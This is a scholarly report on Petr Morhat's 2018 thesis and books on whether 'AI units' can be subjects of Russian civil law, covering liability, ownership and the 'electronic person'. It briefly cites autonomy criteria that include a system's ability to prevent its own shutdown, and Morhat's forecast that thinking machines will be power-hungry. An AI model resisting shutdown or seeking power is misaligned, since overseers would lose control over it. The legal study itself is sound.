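# Petr Morhat's doctoral thesis on the legal personality of "AI units"

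## The thesis, the books around it and the question they address

Petr Morhat (also spelled Morkhat) is a Russian judge and legal scholar. In a doctoral thesis and several books from 2017 and 2018, he examined the place of artificial intelligence in civil law, which governs property, contracts, compensation for harm and intellectual property. He asked whether a machine system can hold rights and duties of its own and, if not, who is responsible for what it does and who owns what it makes. He called these systems "AI units" (юниты искусственного интеллекта), a term for anything that carries artificial intelligence, whether a program on a server or a robot.

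Morhat (2018) set out the problem most compactly in a November article, *Совершенствование российского законодательства в части регулирования правового положения юнитов искусственного интеллекта* (on improving Russian legislation on the legal position of AI units). He wrote that all the other questions about AI and law converge on the unit's legal position, and complained that legal scholars did not agree on what that position could or should be. Nor did they agree on who should bear responsibility for a unit's acts and omissions, on what grounds and by what procedure, or on who holds the rights in works that a unit creates or has a substantial part in creating. He found the literature contradictory and superficial, and the Russian work especially weak.

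He also had practical reasons for raising the matter then. AI systems were starting to produce the kinds of things that intellectual property law protects, and he thought the mismatch between this practice and the Russian statutes was serious enough to threaten disorder. The Russian government had made AI a priority in a series of policy documents, including the Digital Economy programme of July 2017 and a presidential decree on national goals of May 2018. China and Japan had issued their first specialised documents, and drafting was under way in the United States and the European Union. Morhat thought legislators wanted to speed up the technology but also had well-founded fears about where it might lead.

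### Subjects, objects and legal entities

Legal personality (правосубъектность) is the capacity to hold rights and duties and to take part in legal relations. Russian lawyers usually divide it into the capacity to have rights and duties, which every human being has from birth, and the capacity to acquire and exercise them by one's own acts, which comes in full only with adulthood. A newborn can inherit a flat but cannot sell it, so a parent or guardian acts on the child's behalf. Since human beings do not get their rights from being intelligent, it does not follow that an intelligent machine should have rights.

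A subject of law is anyone or anything that has legal personality. Objects of law are what subjects hold rights over, such as things, money, patents and computer programs. If a bakery's delivery van hits a parked car, nobody can sue the van, because it is an object. The claim has to be made against a subject, perhaps the driver or the bakery.

The bakery itself may be a company. Russian civil law treats a company as a legal entity (юридическое лицо), an organisation that has its own property, answers for its debts with that property, makes contracts in its own name and can sue and be sued. The law has long recognised such entities as subjects, so Morhat was not asking whether a non-human can ever be one. It is harder to say whether a machine resembles a company closely enough to be given the same status, because people found a company, run it and sign for it.

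Present Russian law fairly clearly treats an AI program as an object. In *Искусственный интеллект*, an article on AI's first steps towards the status of a subject, Chernousov (2022) points out that the Civil Code protects a program as a work, and therefore as an object, however capable it is. Chernousov, a Moscow magistrate, sorts opinion on changing the law into two main camps. Lawyers in the first want to leave AI among the objects, since they see no need in society or the state for anything else. Those in the second would treat it as a subject to some degree. At the lowest degree, a robot would always depend on somebody, as a pet does or a slave did in Roman law. At an intermediate degree, it could be an independent person with a capacity for rights, though its legal personality would still depend on others. At the highest, it would be fully free, with its own interests and human rights.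 Some authors combine the two camps and treat a program as both object and subject, a position Chernousov expects to be transitional. He thinks recognition of AI as a subject is a distant prospect.

The choice affects both of Morhat's practical questions. Suppose a warehouse robot that has learned its routes from experience injures a worker. If the robot is an object, the court has to find a subject who is responsible for it, such as its owner, operator or manufacturer. The less any of them could have foreseen what the robot would learn, the harder it is to single one out. If the robot is a subject, the worker could in principle claim against it directly, but the claim is worthless unless the robot has property to pay from. Ownership raises a similar difficulty. If a system is an object and composes a melody without any real human contribution, the melody must belong either to a person the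 law designates or to nobody.

Russian lawyers have not settled the question since. In 2026, Uvarkin's *Автономия лица и автономность систем искусственного интеллекта* (on the autonomy of a person and of AI systems) set out to explain why "systems of algorithmic computation" will not be recognized as subjects of law.

### The judge and the degree

When he wrote these works, Morhat sat on the Arbitration Court of the Moscow Region. A Russian arbitration court (арбитражный суд) is a state court for commercial disputes, not a private arbitration body. He also taught at the institute of advanced training of Kutafin Moscow State Law University. He already held the degree of candidate of law, which English-language journals tend to translate as a PhD, as in the byline of *On the Issue of the Legal Definition of the Term «Artificial Intelligence»* (Morhat, 2018).

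Russia has two research degrees where most English-speaking countries have one. The education ministry's order on the councils that hear thesis defences, Minobrnauki's *Об утверждении Положения о совете по защите диссертаций* (2017), lists them separately as candidate of sciences and doctor of sciences. The candidate's degree comes first and is roughly equivalent to a PhD. The doctor's degree requires a second thesis, often written many years later, and has a higher standard. The applicant has to develop theory that amounts to a major scientific achievement, or solve a problem of wide importance. This may explain some of the tone of Morhat's complaints about his predecessors, since a doctoral applicant has good reason to stress that no full-scale theory of the subject exists yet.

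Morhat's adviser was Igor Ponkin, a professor and doctor of law who had first trained as a military nuclear physicist and who also published on AI and law. This comes from Grebennikov (2018), who reviewed Morhat's books in *Искусственный интеллект в правовом пространстве* ("Artificial Intelligence in the Legal Space") and calls Ponkin Morhat's scientific consultant. In Russian practice, doctoral applicants have a consultant, while applicants for the candidate's degree have a supervisor. Grebennikov places both men in the school of the late legal theorist Gennady Maltsev. Morhat drew on both Maltsev and Ponkin in his article on defining AI, which cites Maltsev's book on the social foundations of law and a paper by Ponkin and Alena Redkina on AI and intellectual property, along with a European Parliament study of the ethics of cyber-physical systems.

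### Three books and a thesis

The first book, *Искусственный интеллект: правовой взгляд* ("Artificial Intelligence: A Legal View"), appeared in Moscow in 2017 under the name of the Institute of State-Confessional Relations and Law. It has 257 pages, more than either of the two monographs that followed in 2018 from the Moscow publisher Yuniti-Dana.

One of these is *Правосубъектность юнитов искусственного интеллекта. Гражданско-правовое исследование* ("The Legal Personality of AI Units: A Civil-Law Study"), which has 113 pages, three chapters and 200 notes. According to Grebennikov, Morhat begins by asking whether the legal personality of AI units can be recognised at all, in law and in fact. He reviews the merits and defects of the available models, how far each could apply and what would follow from introducing it. He also discusses liability for a unit's acts and omissions. One of the models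 is the "electronic person" (электронное лицо), a separate legal status for an AI unit, and Morhat offers his own definition of it.

The other monograph, *Право интеллектуальной собственности и искусственный интеллект* ("Intellectual Property Law and Artificial Intelligence"), also has three chapters and runs to 121 pages, with 177 notes. It covers the legal basis, conditions and problems of using AI technologies and units within intellectual property law. In the same year, Morhat also produced a 131-page bibliographic index and a 123-page syllabus for a master's course on AI and law.

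The thesis is a separate work with a confusingly similar title. Fedoruk's *Институт юридической ответственности в контексте развития технологий искусственного интеллекта* (2024), a St Petersburg State University candidate's thesis on legal liability and AI, lists it as *Правосубъектность искусственного интеллекта в сфере права интеллектуальной собственности: гражданско-правовые проблемы* ("The Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence in the Sphere of Intellectual Property Law: Civil-Law Problems"), a doctor of law thesis, Moscow, 2018. Morhat's title combines the subjects of the two monographs, legal personality and intellectual property, but omits the word "unit".

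These works are easy to confuse. The English version of the reference list in Morhat's November 2018 article gives the 113-page monograph on legal personality the title of the one on intellectual property. A later author who cites "Morhat 2018" may mean the thesis or either of that year's monographs, and a conclusion from a monograph is only indirect evidence for the thesis. Still, there is some reason to read them together. Fedoruk writes that Morhat's monographs on AI were based on the thesis, and Grebennikov, who reviewed the two 2018 monographs as one work, saw a single conception in both. The link is weaker for the 2017 book, which came out the year before the thesis.

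Neither Fedoruk's entry nor Morhat's bylines give the institution, the date of the defence, the official opponents (the outside scholars who criticise a thesis at its public defence) or the result of the vote. The bylines still list him as a candidate of law in November 2018 and in Morkhat (2019), *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Proceedings*, an article on AI as a judge's assistant and as an "electronic judge". By September 2024, when he published *A comparative legal study of the practice of considering legal disputes*, he had become a doctor of law, presumably with the 2018 thesis.

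Fedoruk regards the thesis as one of the most striking recent examples of research on the legal personality of AI, thorough in its coverage, with conclusions that are "rather disputable" but still interesting. She favours a different approach, however, and asks whether "quasi-" subjects, "units" and similar novelties are needed, or whether the ordinary rules of liability already cover the harm that AI systems cause. This objection is more fundamental than a disagreement over a particular model of personality, because if the ordinary rules suffice, Morhat loses one of his main reasons for creating a new status.

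### Grebennikov's review

Valery Grebennikov, a professor who headed a department at the law institute of the Peoples' Friendship University of Russia, gave the two monographs of 2018 a very warm review. It appeared in August 2018 in *Lex Russica*, the law journal of Kutafin University, where Morhat taught. Grebennikov thought most writing on AI and law at the time was on the level of glossy magazines. He credited Morhat with the first original theory of AI in the legal sphere and considered his publications of 2017 and 2018 the best available in Russian on the subject. He singled out Morhat's definition of artificial intelligence, which he thought fuller and more fundamental than anyone else's, and the wide use of foreign literature, which made the books useful as reference works.

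It is unclear how much weight this praise can bear. Grebennikov commends the reliability of the results and the polish of the method, but he infers the reliability largely from the number of sources, and he does not reconstruct any of Morhat's arguments or test one against an alternative. His remark that nobody else in Russia had yet published a book in this line of research is more useful as evidence about the field. Morhat had little competition in mid-2018, which limits how much "best in Russian" means.

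The criticisms are more specific. The first is that Morhat's definition did not stress that AI is non-living matter in the biological sense. The definition in the article of that November includes this qualification, so he may have accepted the criticism.

Grebennikov also found strikingly few examples from court practice, though more might have been expected in a sitting judge's books on liability and ownership. This is perhaps partly because there was little to cite. Chernousov discusses two Chinese judgments on AI-assisted texts among the first steps towards protecting such output, but both date from 2019, after the monographs had appeared. However, Grebennikov names one source that was available, a 2011 provision on autonomous vehicles in Nevada's statutes, which contains a legal definition of artificial intelligence that Morhat never mentions.

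Grebennikov called the lack of any practical result a substantial defect. He wrote that Morhat had persuaded readers that the law was overdue for change, but had not told them what to change or whether the Civil Code should have any provisions on the new kind of legal personality. Morhat gave a partial answer within months, in his article of November 2018, which closes with draft amendments on the ownership of what AI produces and a statutory definition of AI. He also considered smart contracts and liability for the military use of autonomous weapons to be urgent matters, but left both outside his topic. He proposed no legislation on the legal personality of AI units, and wrote that none would be needed for at least the next two or three years.

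## What an "AI unit" is and what might qualify it for legal personality

### The carrier and the technology

"Artificial intelligence" can mean a field of research, a technology or a particular machine. A lawyer who asks about rights and liability needs a word for the machine, because a court can order somebody to hand over a machine but not a technology. "AI unit" is such a word. Morhat introduces it in a single sentence of his November 2018 article, which lists the possible carriers as "system, object, device, agent". He does not say why he wanted the term, but his usage suggests that he meant to distinguish particular machines from the technology. He writes of "technologies and units" as a pair, and says that units go through production, programming, sale, self-teaching, destruction and disposal.

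The word "unit" is also neutral about whether AI is a subject or an object of law, whereas "electronic person" suggests a subject and "program" an object. *Искусственный интеллект с точки зрения права* ("Artificial Intelligence from the Point of View of Law"; Ponkin and Redkina, 2018), which Morhat's consultant co-wrote, uses a less neutral term, "cyber-subject" (кибер-субъект), for an autonomous object with fully developed AI, and otherwise refers to "objects with artificial intelligence". Morhat therefore probably did not take "unit" from this article, but it is uncertain who used the word first.

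Other lawyers soon took up the term, often loosely. Novitskaya (2021), in *Правосубъектность «цифрового аватара»* (on the legal personality of a "digital avatar"), applies it to the voice assistants Siri and Alisa. She considers any system a unit with AI if it can create programs, methods or documents after training and can solve the tasks people set it. Fedoruk (2022), in *Автономность как критерий правосубъектности искусственного интеллекта* (on autonomy as a criterion of AI's legal personality), lists "units" among the theoretical constructions she distrusts, but still uses "AI unit" when she summarises another scholar's comparison of robots with animals. In a chapter title of her 2024 thesis, she instead uses "carrier" (носитель) of AI, the word with which Morhat had explained "unit".

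Morhat does not separate the technology from its carrier, since his definition of artificial intelligence begins by calling it a "system (unit)". Rybin (2025), in *Правосубъектность искусственного интеллекта в свете концепций римского права* (on AI's legal personality in the light of Roman law), warns against this confusion when discussing a different definition, by Naumov and Tytyuk. He gives the example of a driverless vehicle, which carries AI but is not itself the technology.

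The difference matters most for software. A delivery robot has a serial number and one body, but a single language model can answer thousands of people at once from several data centres. It is hard to say whether the unit is the model, the server or the individual session, and so whether there is one unit or thousands. Laptev, another lawyer Rybin quotes, expected AI to separate from particular robots and computers and move around the internet. Morhat's four alternatives would allow almost any answer, which is a serious weakness if the unit is to own property or be a defendant.

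### The definition of November 2018

Morhat's scholarly definition is longer than the one he drafted for statute. It describes artificial intelligence as a fully or partly autonomous, self-organising system of computer hardware and software that is not alive in the biological sense. The system may be virtual, existing only as software, or cyber-physical, meaning that its software works together with a physical device such as a robot. It has "emulated" capacities, which its programming reproduces artificially:

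- human-like thinking, such as recognising and generating images and languages, reasoning, reflection and generalisation;
- self-regulation, including self-limitation, adaptation to changing conditions and homeostasis (keeping its own internal state stable);
- independent gathering of information and experience;
- "genetic search", a trial-and-error method that carries the important features of "parental" information over to later "generations";
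- learning and self-teaching, including from its own mistakes, along with something he calls "self-homologation";
- independent and creative decisions, the formulation and solution of problems, and the proof of mathematical theorems;
- the design of tests for itself, and the testing of itself and of virtual environments;
- contact with the physical world through sensors, if someone has given the system that ability.

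The definition does not join these items with "or", so read literally, it requires all of them except contact with the physical world, which is conditional. Autonomy may be partial, but Morhat does not say whether the other capacities may be too. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics was clearer about which features are required. According to Fedoruk, it expressly made learning from experience an optional feature of a "smart robot". It also required at least minimal physical support, which would presumably exclude a program without a physical body, while Morhat's definition includes such programs.

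The words "not alive in the biological sense", which Grebennikov had found missing, add little in most cases, since the definition already covers only computer systems. However, Morhat also includes "bio-cybernetic" systems. If that term covers a chip connected to living nerve cells, the definition includes the device but also appears to exclude it for being biologically alive.

### A language-model agent against the list

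In the November article, Morhat does not apply his definition to any particular system. The following illustrative test is this report's own. Suppose that in 2026 an online shop uses a language-model agent to maintain its website. The agent, which has no body, reads customers' complaints, finds the fault in the code, writes and tests a repair, and keeps notes for next time.

The agent fits the human-like thinking part of Morhat's definition well. Even Uvarkin, who firmly opposes legal personality for AI, accepts that such systems produce results identical to those of human thought when they analyse, compare or classify. He objects that language models only imitate understanding, by predicting the next word or part of a word from statistical patterns. That objection may matter for legal personality, but it doesn't affect whether the agent fits the definition, which requires only emulated thinking.

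It also makes decisions, since it chooses between possible repairs and divides the work into steps, and language models can prove theorems. Creativity is a harder case. Uvarkin suspects that the most important difference between AI and humans is that AI cannot produce anything that does not follow from its training, and he doubts that a model could start a new movement in art. The broader claim is hard to maintain. Ponomareva (2023), in *Правосубъектность искусственного интеллекта* ("The Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence"), gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing AI from 2017, though not a language model. It was given the rules of chess but no record of earlier games, learned by playing against itself, and arrived at new ideas that human players now learn from.

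The results for experience, learning and self-regulation depend on what counts as part of the unit. The agent's notes are accumulated experience only if the unit includes the file where it stores them. The agent can correct a mistake after reading an error message, but this may leave the underlying model unchanged. It adapts when a repair fails, but the company that runs the servers does most of what one could call homeostasis.

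Morhat does not explain the obscure term "self-homologation". Ponkin and Redkina use "homologation" for a system's work on itself and its subsystems, including developing common "languages" for communicating internally and with other AIs. If Morhat meant something similar, a possible example is the two Facebook chatbots that, according to Uvarkin, invented their own language while negotiating with each other in 2017. The shop's agent does nothing like this, although it might write a converter between two data formats.

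The agent partly succeeds at self-testing, since it writes tests for its repairs, which is not quite the same as testing itself. Its lack of contact with the physical world does not count against it, because it has no sensors.

Genetic search is the most problematic item because it prescribes a method, while all the others describe what a system can do. A genetic algorithm starts with many candidate solutions, keeps the best, combines or alters them, and repeats. A language model does not generate text this way. The agent could draft ten repairs and improve on the best two, which is similar, or it could run a genetic algorithm as a separate program, but it can do its job without either. If every item is compulsory, an agent that repairs a website unaided may fail to qualify as artificial intelligence merely because it searches differently.

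The list makes more sense as a description of typical capacities, and Morhat seems to have treated it that way himself. In the same article he wrote that AI units were already contributing to a growing number of discoveries and inventions, though few systems in 2018 could have satisfied every item.

### What Morhat says about qualifying for personality

Even if the shop's agent met the whole definition, that would not make it a subject of law. Morhat believed that AI units already existed, yet he saw no need to legislate on their personality for the next few years, so meeting the definition cannot be sufficient for legal personality. The definition identifies the things under discussion, but the November article gives no criterion for deciding which of them ought to have rights or duties.

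The nearest thing to one comes from Morhat's 2018 monograph on intellectual property, which Novitskaya quotes. There he says that a unit's legal personality is, and should be, "multimodal", meaning that its rights and duties should vary with its purpose and capabilities. A program that translates menus and a robot that assists in surgery would presumably have different rights and duties, and the translator might have none. Morhat puts "rights" in quotation marks but not "duties", which perhaps shows some doubt about whether a unit could have rights in the usual sense.

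Morhat adds that the "electronic person" might be introduced at some point, but for now only in very few cases, involving complex robotic systems with AI. Purpose, capability and complexity are therefore all relevant. He does not say how complex a system must be, which capabilities matter most, or whether strength in one factor could make up for weakness in another. A legislator could weigh these factors, but a court could not use them as a test. The thesis itself may be more precise.

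According to Ponomareva, Morhat took a somewhat different position in the other monograph, the one on legal personality. There he held that AI could be recognised either as an object of law or as an electronic person with full legal personality. This is not easy to reconcile with a set of rights tailored to each unit, though he may have meant these as the two ends of a range.

Ponkin and Redkina also thought that status should vary. They saw no reason to treat smart household appliances like a cyber-subject, or a domestic companion like a system that controls weapons. They were more specific than Morhat about what the status should depend on, namely the degree and nature of the system's autonomy from human beings, and they divided this autonomy into five elements:

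- independence in learning and in making decisions;
- cognitive and adaptive autonomy;
- freedom of movement;
- control over its own operation, including the ability to restart itself and to prevent others from switching it off;
- an independent energy supply.

They admitted that each of these still needed fundamental study. Probably not all of these count in favour of legal personality, either. For example, a legislator who learned that a machine could prevent its own shutdown might ban it rather than give it rights.

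The shop's agent would probably remain an object by either standard, because it is not a robotic system, it does not move, and its provider can switch it off.

### Autonomy as a criterion

Autonomy is the feature that appears most often in Russian lawyers' definitions of AI, and Rybin says it has become one of the central arguments for the legal personality of AI units. He also finds it in Morhat's definition. Morhat's view seems to have been more cautious. In a passage that Fedoruk cites, Morhat describes legal personality as always connected with the person's autonomy, but also as something the law extends to non-humans such as corporations. Corporations can do nothing without people, so including them weakens the connection he draws between legal personality and autonomy.

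In reply to the argument from autonomy, Rybin argues that legal personality does not require autonomy. An adult whom a court has declared legally incapable depends entirely on a guardian but remains a subject of law.

That is correct, but it only answers part of the argument. Someone who wants rights for an autonomous machine usually claims that autonomy is sufficient, and can agree with Rybin that it is not necessary. The incapable adult also has legal personality as a human being, a basis that a machine lacks. A better reply would be an example of autonomy without personality, such as animals. Uvarkin points out that they control their own fate to some degree and that Russian law protects them from cruelty but does not treat them as subjects. He also mentions that a New York court declined in 2022 to recognise Happy, an elephant, as a legal person despite her intelligence and social abilities.

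Fedoruk goes further and denies that AI is autonomous at all. In her view, full autonomy means being able to survive independently in nature. If the electricity ran out, a human being could still find food, draw on a rock with charcoal and beat out a rhythm by hand, while the most powerful AI would stop. She would not count a machine that drew its energy from natural sources as autonomous either, because human beings would have developed the technology. This standard seems too strict, since a newborn baby cannot survive alone either, and many adults depend on medicines or machines that other people make. Still, the argument shows how easily lawyers move from a system's independence in one task to its independence in general.

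She also mistakenly counts Ponkin and Redkina among the few who define AI without mentioning autonomy. She quotes only the first part of their definition, and the rest names autonomy as one of the system's properties.

Other writers accept autonomy as a criterion but think AI has not yet met it. Novitskaya quotes Somenkov's 2019 remark that no AI system was fully autonomous or could work without some human involvement. She concludes that once a unit can become autonomous, it will be possible to discuss giving it "some" rights. Morhat's definition avoids Somenkov's objection by accepting partial autonomy, but neither Morhat nor Novitskaya says how much autonomy would be enough for legal personality.

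Uvarkin doubts that more of the same kind of autonomy would ever be enough. A trading robot can buy and sell shares without asking anyone, but it follows a strategy that people built into it, and its user can switch it off or require approval for each trade. The Facebook chatbots invented a language, but they did so to carry out the negotiation their developers had set them. Uvarkin thinks a refusal to negotiate could have been a sign of real autonomy, the kind that belongs to a being with a will of its own. But refusal is an uncertain sign, since language models regularly decline requests, largely because their developers have trained them to.

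### Technical and legal attributes

These disagreements stem from a complaint, made by Tarasov and shared by Rybin, that the definitions in the legal literature list only technical attributes and so do nothing to change how lawyers understand AI. Rybin also criticizes Ponkin and Redkina's definition as overlong, repetitive and overloaded with technical terms. He does not make that criticism of Morhat's definition, and he quotes only its opening.

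Tarasov's objection does apply to Morhat's list, since every capacity on it is technical. That is acceptable if the list only defines AI, just as a traffic law can define a vehicle by its engine and wheels and deal with the driver's duties elsewhere. It becomes a problem when a lawyer treats the definition as a reason for granting rights, moving from "this system learns and decides" to "this system should be a subject" without a further argument.

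Ponomareva argues that reason and cognitive functions are neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personality, since lawyers have never asked whether a state or a company is intelligent. She instead proposes five legal attributes of a subject of law. A subject can exercise rights and duties independently, can bear legal responsibility for wrongful acts, has a legal identity that distinguishes it from others, and has a free legal will and interests of its own. A collective subject also has separate property and organisation. She concludes that AI does not fit this model.

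None of the capacities on Morhat's list establishes any of these features, although independent decision-making has some bearing on the first. The comparison damages his case less than it seems to, because a legislature could supply several of the features. It could register each unit and give it a fund for paying compensation, much as it gives a company a name and separate property, but it could not create a will or interests by statute. Morhat did expect machines to develop something similar. The abstract of his November article predicts that thinking machines will be ambitious and hungry for power, as governments and corporations already are in his view. But he did not include ambition in his definition or among the factors he thought should shape a unit's legal personality.

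## The "electronic person" and the analogy with legal entities

### How a legal entity acts and pays

A legal entity cannot sign a contract by itself, so Article 53 of the Russian Civil Code lets it acquire rights and take on duties through its organs, such as a director or a general meeting, and in some cases through its members. If a bakery's director signs a contract for flour, the bakery owes the price and the director does not. Uvarkin distinguishes between organs forming the entity's will and expressing it. For example, the bakery's members might vote to buy a second oven, and the director would then order it.

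A legal entity is liable for its debts with its own property, so its founders usually do not have to cover them. There are exceptions, such as when the people who controlled a company drove it into bankruptcy. Limited liability makes it safer to start a business but shifts part of the risk to the company's creditors. Rybin points out that a legal entity acquires all its capacities at once, including the capacity to bear liability, when the state registers it.

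Anyone who wants a similar status for a machine has to explain who or what would act as its organ and where its property would come from.

### European and Russian precedents

The European Parliament's resolution on robotics of February 2017 did much to popularise the term "electronic person". Gadzhiev and Voinikanis (2018), a Constitutional Court judge and a legal researcher, discuss it in *Может ли робот быть субъектом права?* ("Can a Robot Be a Subject of Law?"). The Parliament held that, for the time being, humans, not robots, should be liable for harm. It considered making a person liable regardless of fault, or placing liability on whoever had been able to reduce the risk. It envisaged making the most advanced autonomous robots electronic persons only in the long run. These robots would have to compensate for any damage they caused, and might also have certain rights and duties if they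 dealt with third parties independently.

One member, Gilles Lebreton, objected in the debate that this would relieve manufacturers and users of all responsibility. Mady Delvaux, who presented the report, said it only asked the European Commission to study the possible solutions and their consequences. According to Lawyer Monthly, a trade magazine, the Commission later refused the request.

In Russia, the St Petersburg office of the law firm Dentons had already drafted a bill in late 2016, mainly to start a discussion among experts. The bill covered the "robot-agent", a robot that is suited by design to civil-law dealings and whose owner has decided to use it in them. The robot would have legal capacity once its model was registered. The rules on legal entities would apply by analogy when it acted as a party to a contract, and the rules on property would apply when it was itself transferred.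 The owner and possessor would normally remain liable for its actions. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis suspect that the drafters had fairly simple contracting programs in mind, not machines that learn.

Arkhipov and Naumov made the theoretical case in a 2017 article on will and legal personality in robotics legislation. Uvarkin and Rybin report that Arkhipov and Naumov started from the idea that a legal entity is a legal fiction, something the law treats as real for a practical purpose. If the law can create one such person, they reasoned, it can create another with the same features. They also saw a difficulty, because a legal entity is an intellectual construct, whereas a robot is a program built into a thing.

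Rybin replies that one similarity is not enough to fit AI into the Civil Code's category of legal entities. Semenikhin (2023), of the Belarusian prosecutor general's office, also objects to electronic persons, citing the material nature and legal status of computer programs. Tiutcheva (2022) compares AI with human beings and legal entities and concludes that neither kind of personality can fully serve as the basis for an electronic person's.

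### Morhat's version

Grebennikov's review does not quote Morhat's definition of the electronic person or list the models he compared. Other lawyers' accounts are not entirely consistent. Ponomareva reports full legal personality, while Novitskaya quotes a passage about rights that vary from unit to unit.

Rybin, citing a 2019 article by Morhat, classes Morhat's electronic person as a separate kind of status and not as a legal entity. Rybin connects the term with European usage and describes proposals of this type as a compromise between the personality of a human being and that of a legal entity, with restricted capacity. His reading is more consistent with the variable rights than with Ponomareva's account.

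The legal entity still matters to Morhat as a precedent, since corporations are his example of non-human subjects. In his November 2018 article, he calls corporations and governments "ambitious semi-autonomous constructions" that people have long been making. He therefore carries over at least the premise that a subject of law may be artificial. But in that article he does not discuss organs, separate property or registration, or say which features of a legal entity a machine would lack.

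Morhat's variable rights resemble the existing rules for legal entities. Under Article 49 of the Civil Code, an ordinary company can carry on any lawful business, while a charity has only the rights that match the purposes in its charter. A surgical robot with the legal capacity to buy sterile instruments but not to lend money would be limited in a similar way to the charity.

The November article raises the question of liability for a unit's acts but proposes no rule.

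### A delivery robot and an injured cyclist

The following case is invented for this report. A company runs forty delivery robots. One has learned from experience to cut through a courtyard, where it knocks down a cyclist. The cyclist loses 900,000 roubles in earnings and medical costs.

At present the cyclist would sue the company, which has a registered name and address, a bank account and thirty-nine other robots. Russian law makes the owner of a "source of increased danger", such as a car, pay for harm even if the owner was not at fault. If the court puts the robot in this category, the cyclist does not have to prove why the robot chose the courtyard. The company can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the software was defective. But if the company has only 300,000 roubles left, the cyclist cannot get more than that from it, and the founders will not usually have to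 pay the rest.

Suppose the robot is an electronic person and the cyclist sues it instead. The court first has to identify the defendant, so there must be a register. Registration is simple if each robot works independently, but if one program in a data centre controls all forty, the legislature has to decide whether to register one person or forty.

The robot also needs money or property to pay with. Customers pay the company for deliveries, so the robot has no income unless the law or a contract gives it a share. If the company has put 200,000 roubles into a fund for it, the cyclist is still 700,000 short. The robot's most valuable asset may be its own body, and the court would then have to consider whether the robot, though a defendant, could be sold to pay its debt.

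An insurance policy with a limit of one million roubles would solve the cyclist's problem, and Gadzhiev and Voinikanis suggest compulsory registration and insurance for robots. But the company would presumably pay the premium. A legislature could also require the same policy without making the robot a person, just as Russian law requires car owners to insure their liability while treating the car as an object.

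The outcome for the cyclist depends mostly on whether the company also remains liable. If it does, the electronic person is an additional defendant whose money comes mainly from the company. Otherwise, the cyclist may be 700,000 roubles worse off than under the present rules.

A financial loss would raise fewer difficulties. Uvarkin discusses trading robots that turn an investment adviser's recommendation into an order to a broker without the client's direct involvement. A 2021 Bank of Russia directive treats these robots as computer programs that the adviser uses, and Uvarkin regards the order as the client's own. If the shares then fall, the client bears the loss unless he has grounds for a claim against the adviser, so it doesn't matter whether the robot has assets of its own.

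### The argument from will

Uvarkin argues against electronic persons in general and does not mention Morhat. He suspects that their supporters like the analogy with legal entities because it seems to prove that a subject of law needs no will, but he thinks it proves the opposite. However complicated a modern company's decision-making, the will its organs form always comes from human beings. A board may reach a decision that no single director wanted, but people still voted for it. An AI system has no such people inside it, and Uvarkin does not accept that its own operations amount to a will.

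Morhat can cite corporations to show that the law recognises non-human subjects, but not that it recognises subjects without people behind them. This is a serious problem for his comparison between machines and corporations.

Gadzhiev and Voinikanis would reject the premise that a subject needs a will of its own. They go back to the Latin *persona*, which originally meant a theatrical mask. They cite T.-M. Wu's finding that Roman jurists used the word with verbs such as "wear" and "bear", but never with "to be". A human being wore a legal person and was not identical with it. On this view, lawyers may treat other things as legal persons too, and they have done so. Indian courts recognise Hindu idols as legal persons that can own property and sue, and in 2000 the Supreme Court of India gave the same status to the Guru Granth Sahib, the Sikh scripture. Some older writers also considered an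 inheritance a legal person until an heir accepted it.

These cases show that a legal subject need not have a will. But a human caretaker represents the idol in court, much as a guardian manages property for a child, so the cases do not show that a subject can manage without human beings.

The law could do the same for a machine by appointing an operator or manager to sign for the unit, defend it in court and look after its fund. This would meet Uvarkin's argument from will, because a human would supply the will. But the result would be very close to a company that owns one robot, which Russian law already allows. A unit without a human manager would be something new, but the argument from will would apply to it in full. Morhat does not say in his article which he had in mind. Full legal personality, as Ponomareva describes it, suggests a unit that acts for itself.

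Morhat could answer with his prediction that thinking machines will have ambitions of their own, though this doesn't help with existing units. Uvarkin quotes another lawyer, Sarbash, who wrote that robots with free will and interests of their own would be a new subject for civil law. Uvarkin accepts that such an AI is theoretically possible but thinks it would not serve the purposes of human society. So the disagreement over Morhat's future machines is partly about what they will be like and partly about whether anyone should build them.

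### Whether the new status has a purpose

Uvarkin's second objection would apply even to a machine with a will. He sees only one use for an electronic person, which is to bear liability for "its" acts. For that, the machine would need property separate from that of the company that develops and runs it. He argues that lawyers already use legal entities for this purpose and that nobody has shown them to be inadequate for AI. In his view, the new status would only free the developers and operators, who really cause the harm, from liability.

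The delivery company could indeed put each robot into its own subsidiary, with a separate bank account and a place in the register. But this example weakens Uvarkin's claim about shielding, because forty poor subsidiaries could protect the parent company just as well as forty poor electronic persons. The danger comes from placing the risk in an entity that lacks the money to cover it, which existing law already allows to some extent. A legislature can prevent this by leaving the owner liable alongside the unit, as the Dentons bill did in most cases, or by requiring adequate insurance. Uvarkin's claim therefore holds only for electronic persons whose liability replaces the owner's rather than adding to it.

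It is unclear whether the shielding objection applies to Morhat, because his article does not settle who would pay. The objection that the status is redundant clearly applies, at least for liability, because the article identifies nothing the status would do that a company could not.

Gadzhiev and Voinikanis mention that some countries treated ships as legal persons, and quote the American lawyer Bryant Smith's explanation from 1928. Making a ship a person is an effective way to control its owner or other people, even though it does not change the ship's behaviour. A claimant can have a ship detained in port even if its owner is on the other side of the world. Similarly, a fund attached to a registered robot might help someone injured by the robot when its operator is abroad or impossible to find. This is probably the most promising use for an electronic person, although compulsory insurance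 would again meet much of the same need.

Gadzhiev and Voinikanis treat legal personality as a practical device, to adopt or reject after weighing its advantages and disadvantages. They do not claim that it is already needed, and they concede that its value is doubtful for a robot that cannot pay. Their main example is a self-learning drone that injures someone. The manufacturer is responsible for defective software and the owner for training the drone badly, but, as with any machine that learns, it may be very hard to trace the injury to either. An electronic person with money or insurance could then compensate the injured person.

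However, liability without fault would fill it too, and Gadzhiev and Voinikanis list this among the tools that private law already has. They also mention the English-law principle that an employer or principal answers for a subordinate. They recommend comparing costs and benefits but never do so, and their article therefore gives a method for deciding the question but no strong reason to decide it in favour of robots. If the need arises, they would consider making robots a special kind of legal entity, a category they think is flexible enough because it already includes Cossack societies and peasant farms. Their alternative is to treat robots as quasi-subjects, which have some of the features of a subject of law.

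*Of, For, and By the People* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017) concludes that the difficulty of holding electronic persons accountable outweighs the "highly precarious moral interests" that the status might protect. The point about accountability applies to Morhat, but his main concern was liability and ownership rather than moral interests.

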